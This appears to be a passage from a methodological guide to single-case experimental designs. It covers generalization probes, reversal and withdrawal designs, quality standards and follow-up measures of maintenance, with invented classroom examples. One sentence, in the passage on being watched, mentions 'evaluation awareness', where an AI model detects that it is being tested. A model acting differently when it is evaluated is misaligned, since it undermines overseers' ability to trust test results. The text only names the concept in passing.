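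Researchers disagree about whether it is acceptable to measure participants over different periods. Four of the five commentaries on the article by Slocum and colleagues accepted these nonconcurrent designs as strong experiments, although two of the four described measuring everyone over the same period as somewhat better. In the fifth, Kennedy wrote that nonconcurrent designs do not control for outside events. The What Works Clearinghouse gives them its lowest rating. That seems too strict, at least when the gaps are long and the children are well separated, because it would still take a different coincidence to explain each child's improvement. But a therapist who wants her study to count in the Clearinghouse's reviews has to measure the children over the same period.

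She can also add baselines. Kazdin and Kopel recommended at least four, so that if training spreads to one, three may remain usable. This guards against limited transfer but fails if the training improves every behavior at once. It also lets researchers drop any baseline that doesn't fit their conclusion, so they should report all of them. Finally, the therapist could withdraw the training to see whether the behaviors decline together, but skills that last will not decline.

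### Is the trainer or the room responsible?

A therapist who stands on the playground during the probe may change its result. Redd and Birnbrauer (1969), in *Adults as discriminative stimuli for different reinforcement contingencies with retarded children*, showed that an adult can come to control a child's behavior just by walking in. (The title uses the period's term for intellectual disability.) One adult gave children food and praise for playing. A second adult gave rewards on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the children did. The two children studied individually began to play when the first adult entered, but not when the second did.

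The children might have preferred the first adult, or responded to that adult's sex or status. So the researchers first stopped the rewards, then had the adults swap roles. The adult who now rewarded play came to control it. This is good evidence that the link between playing and being rewarded mattered more than anything else about the two adults. Redd (1969), in *Effects of mixed reinforcement contingencies on adults' control of children's behavior*, again found that the adult who rewarded particular behavior gained stimulus control, this time with two boys from different play groups.

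In the invented example, the boy might greet other children on the playground because his therapist is watching, much as the children in Redd and Birnbrauer's experiment played when the rewarding adult came in. A playground baseline doesn't rule this out, because the therapist was a stranger to him then and has rewarded dozens of his greetings by the later probe. Her presence now means something different to him, even though the procedure is the same. This weakness is common, since Arredulfo and colleagues found that experimenters were present during assessments in 65% of the articles they reviewed.

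The remedy is to have someone else run the probes, preferably a person the boy has never seen in the clinic or with the therapist. If that is impractical, the therapist can compare probes run when she is present with those run when she is absent. A greeting rate of 40% with her there and 10% without her would suggest that the boy has learned to greet people when she is around.

A low score may mean that the boy has not learned the behavior well enough to use it elsewhere, or that the playground lacks a cue he depends on. To investigate this problem, Rincover and Koegel (1975) taught ten autistic children a new behavior in a treatment room, then tested each child in an unfamiliar setting. Four of the ten did not transfer the behavior.

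The researchers then tried to find out what had controlled each of these four children's behavior during training. They introduced features of the training sessions, such as the furniture or an incidental movement by the therapist, into the new setting. All four children responded correctly once the right feature was present. Removing and reintroducing that feature let the researchers check that it had produced the correct responses, rather than the child getting used to the new setting.

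A therapist could do the same with the boy on the playground. Perhaps he always heard a door open just before somebody came into the clinic, and learned to say hello in response to that sound. If his greetings increase when she plays a recording of the door on the playground, decrease when she stops, and increase again when she restarts it, she has identified a cue that affects his greeting. The original probe result still shows a failure to transfer, because the playground doesn't normally have that sound. But she now knows that he can greet people there, so teaching him to greet from the beginning wouldn't address the problem.

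This kind of follow-up is much more informative than a second probe with the same low score. It also takes more time, and it works only if the researcher thinks of the right cue, since a fourth feature might matter even if the first three make no difference.

### Rewards, practice and being watched

Giving the boy a token for each greeting during a playground probe may itself teach him to greet people there. But a probe without rewards may cause extinction, in which a behavior becomes less frequent when the reward that maintained it no longer follows.

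An average score can hide extinction during the probes. Suppose the 40% comes from 20 opportunities. Four greetings in the first ten and four in the last ten would suggest a steady but incomplete habit. Six followed by two could mean that the boy arrived ready to greet people and gave up when his greetings went unrewarded. The therapist should therefore record the result of each opportunity. To make extinction less likely, she can also keep the probes short and spread them out, or reward greetings less often in the clinic before the first probe so that he is used to some going unrewarded.

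The earliest responses are especially informative about transfer. At the first few playground opportunities after clinic training begins, the boy has had little chance to learn anything new there. By the thirtieth opportunity, other children may have rewarded his greetings by smiling, answering or inviting him to play. Those rewards don't disqualify the result, because they are part of ordinary life and the therapist didn't schedule them. But he may have learned the later greetings on the playground instead of bringing them from the clinic.

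Repeated probes can also teach the behavior before training starts. Kennedy had argued that a series of baseline sessions largely controls for these testing effects. Slocum and colleagues disagreed, because a stable baseline does not guarantee that the next session will be the same. For example, a shy child might ignore everyone in six probes and feel comfortable enough to say hello in the seventh.

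They solve this by giving the children clearly different numbers of baseline sessions. In the table, A had three playground probes before training, B had six and C had nine. If three probes were enough to teach greeting, B and C should have improved in week 4. Since C's score was still 10% after nine probes, practice alone probably doesn't explain A's improvement after three, unless C was much slower to learn from it.

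A baseline that is already rising is a warning sign. The What Works Clearinghouse checks for this by comparing the last three baseline scores with all the earlier ones. Reviewers pair every earlier score with every later score and calculate the proportion of pairs in which the later one is better, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a child's playground baseline runs 10%, 20%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 30%. Comparing the first three scores with the last three gives nine pairs, with eight improvements and one tie:

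proportion = (8 + 0.5) / 9 ≈ 0.94

The Clearinghouse allows at most 0.85 for its top rating, though it calls this cutoff "relatively arbitrary". A value of 0.94 means that a further rise after training would be poor evidence that the training transferred, but it doesn't show whether the child learned from the probes, grew more confident or made a friend.

People may also behave differently when they are watched, particularly adults who know what the observers hope to see. (AI developers face a version of this problem, called evaluation awareness, when a model can detect that it is being tested.) In the telepractice study, Mediha recorded herself with Rami during routines she chose, and the researchers scored a randomly selected three-minute portion of each session. Random selection kept anyone from picking her best three minutes, but she still decided when to film. She told the researchers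 that she also used the strategies "away from the cameras", and she may well have, but they can't confirm this from the videos.

Observation can inflate the measured gain, because participants know better what to do for the camera after training than before it. This problem would be smaller if people who are normally present took the measurements at times the participant can't predict. Those measurements may be less accurate, though, since a teacher supervising forty children at recess will miss some greetings.

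Slocum and colleagues point out that staggered starts also help rule out drift in the observers' judgment. If observers become less strict with time, with experience or after a particular event, the drift is unlikely to coincide with the start of training for every child. But staggering doesn't protect against an observer who knows which child has just started training and expects an improvement, because that expectation begins when the training does. It is safer to have people who don't know when each child was trained score video recordings.

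Finally, a probe may be too much like the training. The therapist could bring the same puppet to the playground, say "Look who's here!" as she always does, and record that the boy waves. The place is new, but most of what he responds to may be familiar. The Clearinghouse has a rule against outcome measures that contain content or materials participants saw in only one condition, a problem it calls overalignment. It makes exceptions for skills that require explicit teaching and for measures with broad educational relevance.

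These exceptions are reasonable when the question is whether the training worked. If a researcher teaches a child the steps for washing his hands, she should be able to measure whether he follows those steps. But the exceptions also allow a study to pass the overalignment rule with a measure that consists entirely of what the researcher taught. To find out whether the skill transfers, she would have to test the child at a different sink, or with a different kind of soap dispenser.

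### What the quality standards require

These precautions matter only if a study includes a generalization probe, and the main standards for special education research don't require one. The Clearinghouse requires accurate measurement, including a second observer for at least 20% of the data points, and a design with at least three opportunities to demonstrate an effect. A study of clinic greetings could therefore receive its top rating even if nobody had watched the children outside the clinic.

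The Council for Exceptional Children's *Standards for Evidence-Based Practices in Special Education* (2014) also requires no data on generalization or maintenance. It does require a description of the setting and participants, at least three demonstrations of the effect, and socially important outcomes. A practice can qualify as "evidence-based" with five sound single-case studies that show positive effects and have at least 20 participants in total, provided that no sound study finds negative effects and positive studies outnumber neutral or mixed ones by at least three to one. It could therefore qualify even if every study measured behavior only where the training took place.

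The Council says its indicators are the minimum for a trustworthy study, not for an ideal one. That is a fair defense of the individual indicators, but it is less convincing for the label "evidence-based", because a teacher who sees that label will probably assume the practice helps children outside the training sessions.

The Council's scoring rules may even discourage researchers from looking. A single-case study counts as positive if the practice has a meaningful effect in at least 75% of cases. When a study has two measures of the outcome under review, each measure counts as a separate case. Suppose three children all improve in the clinic, but only one improves on the playground:

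clinic greetings only: 3 of 3 cases = 100%

clinic and playground greetings: 4 of 6 cases = 67%

If reviewers treat playground greetings as a second measure of the same outcome, the disappointing probe result changes the study's rating from positive to "neutral or mixed" effects. The researchers can't leave that result out, because the Council requires them to report every measure of the outcome under review, but they could have avoided it by not testing for transfer there. Reviewers could remove this incentive to skip probes by rating transfer separately from the effect under training conditions.

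The Risk of Bias in N-of-1 Trials (RoBiNT) Scale, which researchers use to rate experiments on single individuals, includes generalization as one of its 15 items, each worth up to two points. Seven items concern whether the training caused the change. The other eight, including generalization, concern how widely the result applies and how to interpret it. A study without generalization data loses at most 2 of the 30 points, so it can still score well. An earlier version of the scale had 11 yes-or-no items, one of them for evidence of generalization.

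Critics have also objected that the Clearinghouse's review process does not capture the details needed to judge generalization. This objection comes from a comparison of several sets of standards, which led to similar conclusions about whether training had caused an effect but differed considerably in how they dealt with generalization. Hitchcock, Kratochwill and Chezan (2015), in *What Works Clearinghouse Standards and Generalization of Single-Case Design Evidence*, replied that this was a reasonable conclusion if one looked only at the design standards. But reviewers also use a protocol for each review and a guide for single-case studies, and these collect information relevant to generalization. The reply also describes a threshold for judging how much evidence is available.

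The reply answers the criticism, but both mostly concern generality, which is whether a finding holds for other people and places. A reviewer can use a guide to record each participant's age, disability and school and still not learn whether any of them used the new skill at recess. Hitchcock and colleagues also argue that it makes little sense to ask where a result applies until someone has shown that the training caused it. That is a good reason to check the clinic results first, but not to leave the playground out of the study, especially since a baseline there has to be taken before the training.

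## What does a reversal design show, and why can it conflict with showing maintenance?

Suppose a teacher wants Nora, a quiet pupil, to speak up more in class. An observer counts Nora's comments in each day's half-hour discussion. After a baseline, the teacher starts a small training program. She reminds Nora beforehand to join in, praises her for every comment, and lets her put a sticker on a chart afterwards. Later she stops the program for a while, then restores it. These are the invented averages for this ABAB experiment:

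| Phase | Comments per discussion |
|---|---|
| A1: baseline | 2 |
| B1: training | 8 |
| A2: training removed | 3 |
| B2: training restored | 8 |

Nora's comments rise by 6 when the training starts, fall by 5 when it stops, and rise by 5 when it returns. A new seat next to a friend could explain the first rise, but it could explain the fall and second rise only if Nora lost the seat when the training stopped and got it back when the training returned. The training is a much more likely cause.

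The same numbers show that the change did not last. Nora gained 6 comments during training and kept only 1 of them:

share of the gain kept = (3 − 2) / (8 − 2) ≈ 0.17

A researcher who wanted to prove that the program worked would be pleased with this result, but Nora's parents might not be. What pleases one disappoints the other, because the comments she loses in A2 and the comments she keeps add up to the original gain:

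comments lost + comments kept = (8 − 3) + (3 − 2) = 6

If Nora had kept 5 of the 6 comments, the only evidence linking her improvement to the program would have been a drop of one comment. A drop that small can be convincing if a child's scores hardly vary from day to day, but most children's scores vary more than that.

The average for A2 can also hide how quickly the behavior declined. Suppose Nora's six scores in A2 were 7, 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Their average of 3 suggests that she kept a little of her gain, but she had lost all of it by the third day. If the teacher had restored the program after two days, the average would have been 6, and the teacher might have concluded that two-thirds of the gain had lasted. The textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research* tells researchers to wait until responding reaches a steady state before changing phases.

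### When the behavior stays high

Now suppose Nora makes 8 comments per discussion in A2 and still makes 8 when the training returns. Her scores have changed only once, when training began, so the experiment gives little more evidence that training caused the change than a baseline followed by training would. The last phase adds almost no evidence because her scores had not fallen when the training was withdrawn.

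One textbook chapter, *15.2 Types of Single-Systems Research Designs*, concludes that if a client continues to improve after the treatment stops, the treatment "is likely to have lasting effects". That may be what happened with Nora. Perhaps the program got her talking, her classmates answered her, and she now enjoys the discussions enough to continue without stickers. But there are at least three other possible explanations for her continued participation.

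Something other than the program may have caused the improvement. If Nora moved next to her friend on the day the training began and has sat there ever since, her scores could look the same even if the training had no effect.

Nora may also have learned something she can't unlearn. Perhaps she used to think that pupils had to wait for the teacher to call on them, and the first reminder corrected her. She won't forget that just because the stickers have stopped. This is still a form of maintenance, but the praise and stickers may have contributed nothing. A reversal design was then the wrong way to test the program, because the teacher can't return Nora to her state before the reminder, whereas AI developers can go back to a saved earlier copy of a model.

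Finally, the teacher may not have removed the whole program. She has put the chart away, but she may still smile whenever Nora speaks, and Nora may be counting her own comments. This is a particular risk with training that teaches people to monitor themselves. *Supporting the Conversational Behavior of Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorders with Self-Monitoring* describes an eight-week ABAB study with four baseline sessions, six with the training, five without it and four with it restored. The researchers chose this design partly because they could easily discontinue both the self-monitoring and the accompanying videos. But they can't stop an adolescent from silently keeping track of how a conversation is going.

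They also considered the design suitable because they suspected that conversational behavior depended on the participants' current surroundings. This is a sensible reason to choose an ABAB design, but it means they expected the improvement to fade without support. Researchers who expect a behavior to last have less reason to choose this design, so published ABAB studies are probably a poor guide to how often trained behavior lasts.

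A baseline can also contain part of the treatment. Earlier single-case studies of cognitive analytic therapy, a talking therapy, used the assessment sessions as the baseline, and critics objected that the patient was already meeting the therapist. *Effectiveness of cognitive analytic therapy for bipolar affective disorder*, a 2022 study of one patient, therefore divided the baseline into a period without therapist contact and a period of assessment sessions. If the patient had improved during the assessments, the researchers would have seen it before the therapy itself began.

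### Telling the explanations apart

Nora's teacher can easily check some of these explanations. If the observer also counts the reminders, praise and smiles Nora receives in A2, the record will show whether the teacher really stopped. A longer A2 phase would help distinguish a lasting change from a slow decline.

The teacher could also praise Nora for listening quietly. If her comments then fell to 2, they would still depend on what the teacher praised. That result would make the program a more plausible cause of the original rise, though the new seat could still have caused it. But the procedure would teach a shy child to be quiet again, which few teachers or parents would accept.

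In one older usage, a "reversal" meant switching the reward to a competing behavior, while a "withdrawal" meant only removing the reward. Wine, Freeman and King (2014), in *Withdrawal Versus Reversal*, report that many researchers now use the two words interchangeably. Readers of a study that says a behavior persisted through a "reversal" should therefore check which procedure the researchers used, because a behavior that continues after praise ends might not continue when a competing behavior is praised.

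None of these checks deals well with the new seat. The teacher could address it by adding two more pupils, Omar and Pia, and starting training at a different time for each pupil, which is a multiple-baseline design. Todd (2001) recommends combining a multiple-baseline design with a reversal when the behavior is reversible, and calls the combination highly effective for showing experimental control.

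The combination is useful for studying maintenance even if the behavior does not reverse. If the pupils' comments fall after the teacher removes the program, she has more evidence that it caused the improvement. If their comments stay high, the staggered starts still support the causal claim, whereas a simple ABAB design would need a decline to support it. She can then interpret the high scores as maintenance once she has checked that the program was completely removed.

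### The conflict between proving an effect and making it last

Hartmann and Atkinson described this conflict in a 1973 note called *Having Your Cake and Eating It Too*. A therapist wants an improvement to continue after treatment, but a researcher who uses a reversal design needs it to disappear when treatment stops. If the improvement persists fully, the experiment can't show that the treatment caused it.

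In the bipolar study, the researchers predicted that the patient would do better during active treatment than during the baseline and withdrawal phases. They also predicted that the improvements would last through the follow-up period after therapy ended. These predictions can both be true, since therapy resumed after the withdrawal phase and may have had a more lasting effect the second time. But if the patient had stayed well when the therapist first withdrew treatment, that good outcome would have counted against the first prediction.

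Researchers can sometimes learn about both cause and durability from a slow decline after treatment is withdrawn. *Effects of a Standing Program for Ambulatory Children with Myelomeningocele* is a 2025 study of children who have a severe form of spina bifida but can walk. The researchers used an ABABA design, which adds a final phase without the program. They wanted the extra cycle to strengthen the causal evidence and rule out maturation, and also wanted to learn how long the effects lasted.

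Suppose the program raises a child's strength score from 20 to 30. A week after it stops, the score is 28, and after six weeks it is 21. The eventual decline is evidence that the program caused the gain, and the score of 28 shows that the child kept most of it for at least a week. The same pattern after the second round of training would strengthen both conclusions. This works for outcomes like strength, which fade over weeks, but it takes long phases and many measurements. The researcher can't draw both conclusions if the effect vanishes overnight, because the gain wasn't maintained, or if it never fades, because there is no reversal to show that the program caused it.

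In *Toward a Methodology of Withdrawal Designs for the Assessment of Response Maintenance*, Rusch and Kazdin (1981) distinguished studies of maintenance from studies of acquisition, which test whether training produces a behavior. In an acquisition study, the subject needs to detect that conditions have changed, because the researcher is looking for a clear difference between phases. In a maintenance study, the researcher wants the subject not to detect the change, so that the behavior continues as if training were still going on.

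Nora's teacher should therefore remove the reminders, praise and stickers all at once to get a clear reversal, and might even announce that the program is over. But to help Nora keep speaking, the teacher should remove them so gradually that no day feels very different from the day before.

This explains why the same removal can't serve both purposes well, but it also suggests a weak idea of maintenance. If Nora keeps talking only because she hasn't noticed that the stickers have stopped, she may stop talking when she does notice. It would be better if she noticed and kept talking because she had come to enjoy the discussions. Scores could stay high during a gradual withdrawal in either case, so the teacher would need to keep measuring after Nora has had plenty of time to notice.

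### Removing the training piece by piece

Rusch and Kazdin proposed three "withdrawal designs" for studying maintenance once a researcher has shown that the training works. (Many papers, including the bipolar and spina bifida studies, also use this name for ordinary reversal designs.) In all three, the researcher treats the training program as a package of parts that can be removed separately.

In a sequential-withdrawal design, the researcher removes one part of the intervention at a time until none remain. Nora's teacher might stop the stickers and wait for the scores to settle, then stop the praise, and finally stop the reminders. If Nora's comments go 8, 8, 8 and then drop to 4 when the reminders stop, the teacher can bring the reminders back and try again later. The teacher has learned that Nora could manage without stickers and praise, at least while the reminders continued.

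In a partial-withdrawal design, the researcher removes some or all of the program from only one baseline of a multiple-baseline design. For example, the teacher could remove the whole program for Nora while Omar and Pia continue with it. If Nora then makes fewer comments, the teacher learns that Omar and Pia might do the same, before removing the program for either of them.

A partial-sequential withdrawal design combines these methods. The researcher removes the parts one after another, but doesn't do so for everyone at once. This is one possible schedule, showing what each pupil still receives:

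| Weeks | Nora | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reminders, praise, stickers | Reminders, praise, stickers | Reminders, praise, stickers |
| 3–4 | Reminders, praise | Reminders, praise, stickers | Reminders, praise, stickers |
| 5–6 | Reminders | Reminders, praise | Reminders, praise, stickers |
| 7–8 | Nothing | Reminders | Reminders, praise |

Omar is always one step behind Nora, and Pia is one step behind Omar, so if Nora stops talking in week 5, the teacher can delay removing Omar's praise. If all three pupils become quiet in the same week, the cause is more likely to be a dull topic or an outbreak of colds than the removal of a different part for each pupil. If each pupil becomes quiet soon after losing the praise, the praise probably still mattered.

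### The lunch-break and street-crossing studies

Rusch and Kazdin drew on studies that Rusch had helped to run. In one, *Teaching Mentally Retarded Adults to Time-Manage in a Vocational Setting* (1980), Sowers, Rusch and colleagues taught three adults who could barely tell the time to take lunch and other breaks on schedule. Each trainee received a card with drawings of clock faces showing that person's assigned times, and had to act when the real clock matched a drawing.

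Before work, the trainers told the trainees what to do. They praised correct responses and followed errors with reprimands, more instruction and, in some cases, a delayed or canceled break. Once the trainees were managing their time independently, the trainers removed the pre-work instruction and then the feedback.

Two of the trainees kept responding correctly at high levels. The third got worse when the trainers removed the instruction before work. The trainers brought back the parts they had removed, then withdrew them again, and this time the trainee kept the skill. Rusch and Kazdin report the study as a successful sequential withdrawal without any loss, which is true of how the study ended but omits the third trainee's earlier decline.

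The trainee lost the skill the first time instruction was removed but kept it after a later removal, so a researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have been wrong about what this person could eventually do. The extra training may have helped, or the trainee may have become used to losing the instruction. Only one trainee showed this pattern, and there was no comparison, so it is hard to say which.

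The trainers never took away the card, and the trainees' ability to tell the time hardly improved. The study therefore shows that the trainees could keep to a schedule with the card after instruction and feedback ended, but they would probably have had trouble without it. Relying on the card seems fine in practice, since plenty of people would miss meetings without a calendar. But "the skill was maintained" would mislead a reader who took it to mean that all the training had ended.

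The street-crossing study ended less neatly. In *Training Severely Handicapped Students to Cross Partially Controlled Intersections*, Vogelsberg and Rusch (1979) taught three school-aged students with severe disabilities to cross where only some of the traffic was controlled. They divided crossing into four skills:

- approaching the curb and stopping there,
- looking behind, ahead, left and right,
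- stepping off when no cars were coming, and
- walking quickly to the other side.

The students received instruction before each attempt and feedback on it. Feedback was enough to teach them to approach and to walk, but they learned to look for cars only after practicing it repeatedly. When the researchers removed the feedback, looking declined, but the students maintained the other three skills.

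Averaging the four skills would have badly misrepresented this result. A student who approached, stepped and walked correctly every time but never looked would average 75%, which sounds fairly good, yet that student would be in more danger than one who refused to leave the sidewalk. Even the good score for stepping is somewhat suspect, because a student who steps off without looking will often happen to do so at a safe moment if the road is quiet.

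Vogelsberg and Rusch took the decline as a sign that the students would lose everything they had gained if the remaining parts of the training ended too. They didn't test this, and it goes further than the data, since the students had kept three of the four skills. But assuming it was a reasonable precaution, given the traffic. They added rehearsals, in which each student performed the whole sequence with the trainer, and then had the trainer model it. The students made more independent decisions to step off and walk across. Probes at intersections not used for training suggested that all three students used the skills appropriately there too.

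The study gives a good reason to remove training in parts. The researchers found a weakness when they removed only the feedback, while the trainer was still present and other parts of the program were still available. If they had removed everything at once, they might have learned about the weakness from a near miss.

### What a successful withdrawal leaves open

Rusch and Kazdin cautioned that even if a behavior survives a gradual withdrawal of training, the withdrawal may not have needed to be gradual. The two trainees who kept taking their breaks on time might have done just as well if the trainers had stopped the instruction and feedback on the same day. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the training abruptly from some people and gradually from others. Trying both on the same person is less informative, because someone who has been through one withdrawal and retraining may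 react differently to the next.

The order of removal also complicates the results. Suppose Nora keeps commenting as often when the stickers stop and then when the praise stops, but comments less when the reminders stop. The reminders may have been essential, or any one of the three parts may have been enough to keep her commenting, and she commented less because the last one was gone. She might also have been slow to react to the loss of praise. The teacher could investigate by bringing back only the praise. If Nora's comments increase again, the reminders weren't essential.

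Rusch and Kazdin also warned that one subject's response to a withdrawal may not predict another's. This is a serious problem for partial withdrawal, which is useful in practice mainly because one person's response can serve as an early warning for the rest. In the lunch-break study, a trainer who had tried the withdrawal on either of the two successful trainees would have wrongly expected the third to manage. Predictions are more reliable after several people have responded alike, which is a good reason to use the staggered schedule.

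It is also risky to predict whether a person will maintain one behavior from whether they maintain another. The street crossers needed extra practice to learn to look, and that was the skill they lost. Researchers could therefore begin a partial withdrawal with the skill that was hardest to teach. If people keep that skill, there is more reason to hope they will keep the easier ones. If losing it would be dangerous, it makes more sense to start with a skill whose loss would be harmless.

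### The ethics of removing a treatment that works

Nora loses little if she is quiet for a week, but removing a treatment that has stopped a child from hitting his own head could injure him. *Using Single-Case Designs in Practical Settings* (Lanovaz, Turgeon and colleagues, 2019) points out that withdrawal may be undesirable, impractical or unethical outside a research setting. Parents and staff who have seen a child improve may also refuse to stop the treatment, or may quietly continue it, which makes the removal incomplete.

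A common reply is that the removal can be short and that an ABAB study ends with the treatment restored, which is often good enough when the behavior is harmless. But a phase has to be long enough to show a pattern, and the What Works Clearinghouse's minimum of three measurements per phase applies to reversal designs too, as *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* points out. For a child who injures himself, even one measurement without treatment might be too many. A very short removal is also a poor test of maintenance, because five good days are weak evidence about the next five months.

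A better reply is that most treatments end anyway, because the school year finishes, the therapist moves away, or the funding runs out. If Nora is going to lose her program in June, it is kinder to remove it in April, while her teacher can still restore it. She may also no longer need it, and then the teacher can stop reminding and rewarding her for something she does by herself. This argument is much stronger for testing maintenance than for proving a cause, because the person can benefit from the answer. It also favors gradual withdrawal, since the trainer can restore a part at the first sign of decline, as Sowers and colleagues did.

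In the spina bifida study, each participant received a summary of their own results, which they could discuss with their medical provider if they were thinking of buying the standing equipment. Seeing what happens without the equipment would help a family decide whether it is worth the money. But an ABABA study ends without the treatment, so a family that can't afford the equipment may lose whatever benefit it gave.

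Participants can also have a say in the removal of treatment. In the bipolar study, the patient, the therapist and the research team planned the experiment together. A patient who helps decide when treatment will pause is much better off than one who learns of the pause only on arrival. This is harder to arrange with young children or people with severe disabilities, who took part in much of the research on maintenance and often can't give informed consent themselves.

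Researchers can also avoid removing the treatment by using a multiple-baseline design, though some participants then have to wait for a treatment that may help them. They can also use a changing-criterion design, in which the researcher raises the target in steps. Nora might need three comments to earn a sticker, then five, then eight. If her comments rise to each new target and stay there until the next, the program is probably responsible, and she never has to go without it. But neither design shows what would happen without the program, so a researcher who wants to measure maintenance still has to end it.

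Lanovaz and colleagues asked whether researchers always need to repeat an effect within the same person. They checked whether the first change from baseline to treatment predicted later results in 501 ABAB graphs from theses and dissertations. The initial effect was replicated at least once in about 85% of cases, and its size may help predict replication. They suggest that replication might be unnecessary above some threshold, but they call this idea "rather controversial" and want more research before practice changes.

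The 85% is encouraging, but in about one case in seven the initial effect was not replicated. Students who plan an ABAB study tend to choose behavior they expect to reverse, so the figure may not apply to skills that people hope will last. A pupil who made 8 comments in every phase after the first baseline would presumably count as a failure to replicate, even if the program had worked and its effect had lasted.

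## How is maintenance measured after training ends?

Rusch and Kazdin's withdrawal designs show whether a behavior continues over days or weeks when training is removed. To learn whether it lasts for months or years, a researcher needs a follow-up assessment, which measures the behavior some time after training has ended.

Suppose Nora's speaking program ends in June, when she makes 8 comments per discussion. An observer returns in November and counts 7, and the school reports that her improvement "was maintained at follow-up". The 7 comments would mean different things depending on whether Nora now speaks up without any help, her new teacher heard about the program and started praising her comments, or the school restarted the whole program in September.

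If the program is still running, Nora's score shows that it still works, but not what she would do without it. Similarly, if someone can easily read road signs with glasses after wearing them for two years, that doesn't show that their eyesight has recovered.

### What is still in place

McDougale, Richling and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mastery Criteria and Maintenance* that the "maintenance" period after a person masters a skill may involve no further teaching, less frequent teaching, or occasional probes to decide whether more teaching is necessary. The word alone does little to identify which of these a study used. A child who scores 90% after six months of less frequent teaching was still being taught during those months, so the score doesn't show whether the skill would last without teaching.

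Even when the training has completely ended, a low score is hard to interpret if the researcher has only a score from the last week of training to compare it with. Two things have changed since then, because time has passed and the support has gone. In this invented example, Nora and Omar look the same to anyone who sees only the first and third columns:

| Comments per discussion | June, program running | June, program paused for a week | November, no program | November, first days of restored program |
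|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Omar | 8 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Nora never spoke up much without the program, and she speaks up again as soon as it returns, so she lost nothing between June and November. Omar spoke up without the program in June but had lost the habit by November, and he will need some time to get it back. The teacher can distinguish the two cases only because she measured both pupils without the program before the summer and with it afterward.

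The simplest way to make a follow-up interpretable is to run it under the same conditions as the baseline. In *The Effect of Bug-in-Ear eCoaching on Pre-Service Teachers' Implementation*, the researchers ran the maintenance sessions the same way as the baseline sessions. Because the trainee teachers had the same amount of help in both, the researchers could directly compare how they worked before and after the coaching.

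### When to come back, and how often

The delay before a follow-up measurement should depend on how long the behavior is needed. If Nora's parents want her to speak up throughout secondary school, a good result two weeks after the program ends is only mildly reassuring. Richard Foxx argued for much longer follow-ups in a 2013 article, *The Maintenance of Behavioral Change*. But according to *Parent-Implemented Telepractice Autism Intervention*, many studies of parent training take only two or three maintenance measurements, all within six months.

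The telepractice study also describes a longer follow-up by Binnendyk and Lucyshyn, who helped a family with an autistic child who refused food. They took measurements one week, five weeks, six weeks and 26 months after the program ended. The improvements reportedly lasted, but at 26 months the parent and child did not complete all of the feeding routines successfully. Because there were no measurements between six weeks and 26 months, the data do not show when the problems began.

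There is no agreed schedule for follow-ups. Researchers who reviewed 103 studies of young autistic children say the field lacks guidance on measuring maintenance. In the bug-in-ear study, researchers measured maintenance 1, 3, 5 and 7 weeks after coaching for the first pair of participants, and 1, 3 and 5 weeks after coaching for the others. Measuring every two weeks works well over two months but requires many measurements over two years.

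Researchers can instead measure after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks, doubling the time since training at each step. If the behavior is present at week 8 and gone at week 16, it probably lasted between two and four months. These six measurement points cover more than seven months and are closest together in the early weeks, when a researcher can still do something about a rapid loss. Measuring on two or three days at each point also helps, because a child may have a cold on one of them.

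Researchers also have to decide what to count. Four years after her training, Mediha still carried out the communication strategies accurately, but she used them much less often with Rami than she had with his older brother. This did not worry the researchers, who had encouraged her to follow her children's lead and expected the rate to vary. If they had counted only how often she used the strategies, they might have reported a large loss.

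Some families move during a long delay, and those who can still be reached three years later may be the ones for whom things went well. Suppose a researcher trains ten children, later finds six, and sees that five have kept the skill. That is 83% of the children she found, but the figure for all ten could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on the four who are missing. Most single-case studies have only a handful of participants, so losing even one can affect the result.

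Who takes the measurement and where also matters. A follow-up in the clinic with the original therapist is the most direct test of whether the behavior lasted under the conditions where the child learned it, but the therapist's presence can affect the score, as it can in a generalization probe. A follow-up at home with a new observer is more useful to the family. Ideally, the researcher does both, because a poor score at home could mean either that the behavior didn't last or that it never transferred there.

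To guard against drift in the observers' judgment, the researcher can mix videos from the training period with the new ones and ask someone who doesn't know the dates to score them all.

### Behavior that transfers and then disappears

In *Research on the difference between generalization and maintenance in extra-therapy responding*, Koegel and Rincover (1977) continuously recorded autistic children's responding in therapy and in a setting outside it. One child never transferred the behavior to the outside setting. The other children did, but they did not maintain it there.

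Continuous recording showed that the child whose behavior never transferred needed help getting started in the new setting, while the others needed a reason to continue. A single measurement outside therapy, taken at the end, would have shown poor results for all of these children, and the researchers might have assumed that they had the same problem.

In a second experiment, Koegel and Rincover found that two factors affected how long the responding lasted outside therapy. The first was partial reinforcement during therapy, or rewarding only some of the correct responses. A child used to a reward for about one response in five may take much longer to notice that the rewards have stopped than a child who received one every time. The second factor was noncontingent reinforcement in the outside setting, where the child received rewards whatever he did. These rewards may have made that setting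 feel more like therapy.

These results complicate any follow-up that claims to have removed the rewards. A researcher might hand out sweets before the session to thank the children for taking part. Even though she doesn't reward correct responses, the sweets may keep the behavior going for a while. A report should therefore list every reward available at follow-up, including those unrelated to the target behavior. It should also say how often the trainer was giving rewards when training ended. If one child received a reward for every response and another for one in five, the first child's behavior may have faded by a test a week later, while the second child's may not have had time to fade yet.

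### What happens to the person afterwards

*Some Generalization and Follow-Up Measures on Autistic Children in Behavior Therapy* (Lovaas, Koegel, Simmons and Long, 1973) reports on the treatment of 20 autistic children. All the children improved during treatment, some more than others. When the researchers measured them again one to four years after treatment, children whose parents had learned to carry out the therapy had continued to improve, while those who had gone to institutions had regressed.

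An average across all the children would have described neither group well. The children in institutions no longer received the therapy, so their scores show how much of the improvement remained without it. The other children had lost their therapists, but their parents still used the same methods. Their progress is evidence that gains can last after the professionals leave if someone else continues the therapy, but it provides little evidence of what would have happened if the parents had stopped too.

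The comparison is also weak evidence that the parents' training made the difference. The children weren't randomly assigned to homes or institutions, and families who kept a child at home may have had more money and time, or a child who was easier to look after. The researchers got better evidence when they briefly restored the therapy for children who had been institutionalized, and the original gains returned for a time. As in a reversal design, the same children did better with therapy than without it, so differences between families can't explain the change. The recovery also suggests that the children had not entirely lost what they had learned.

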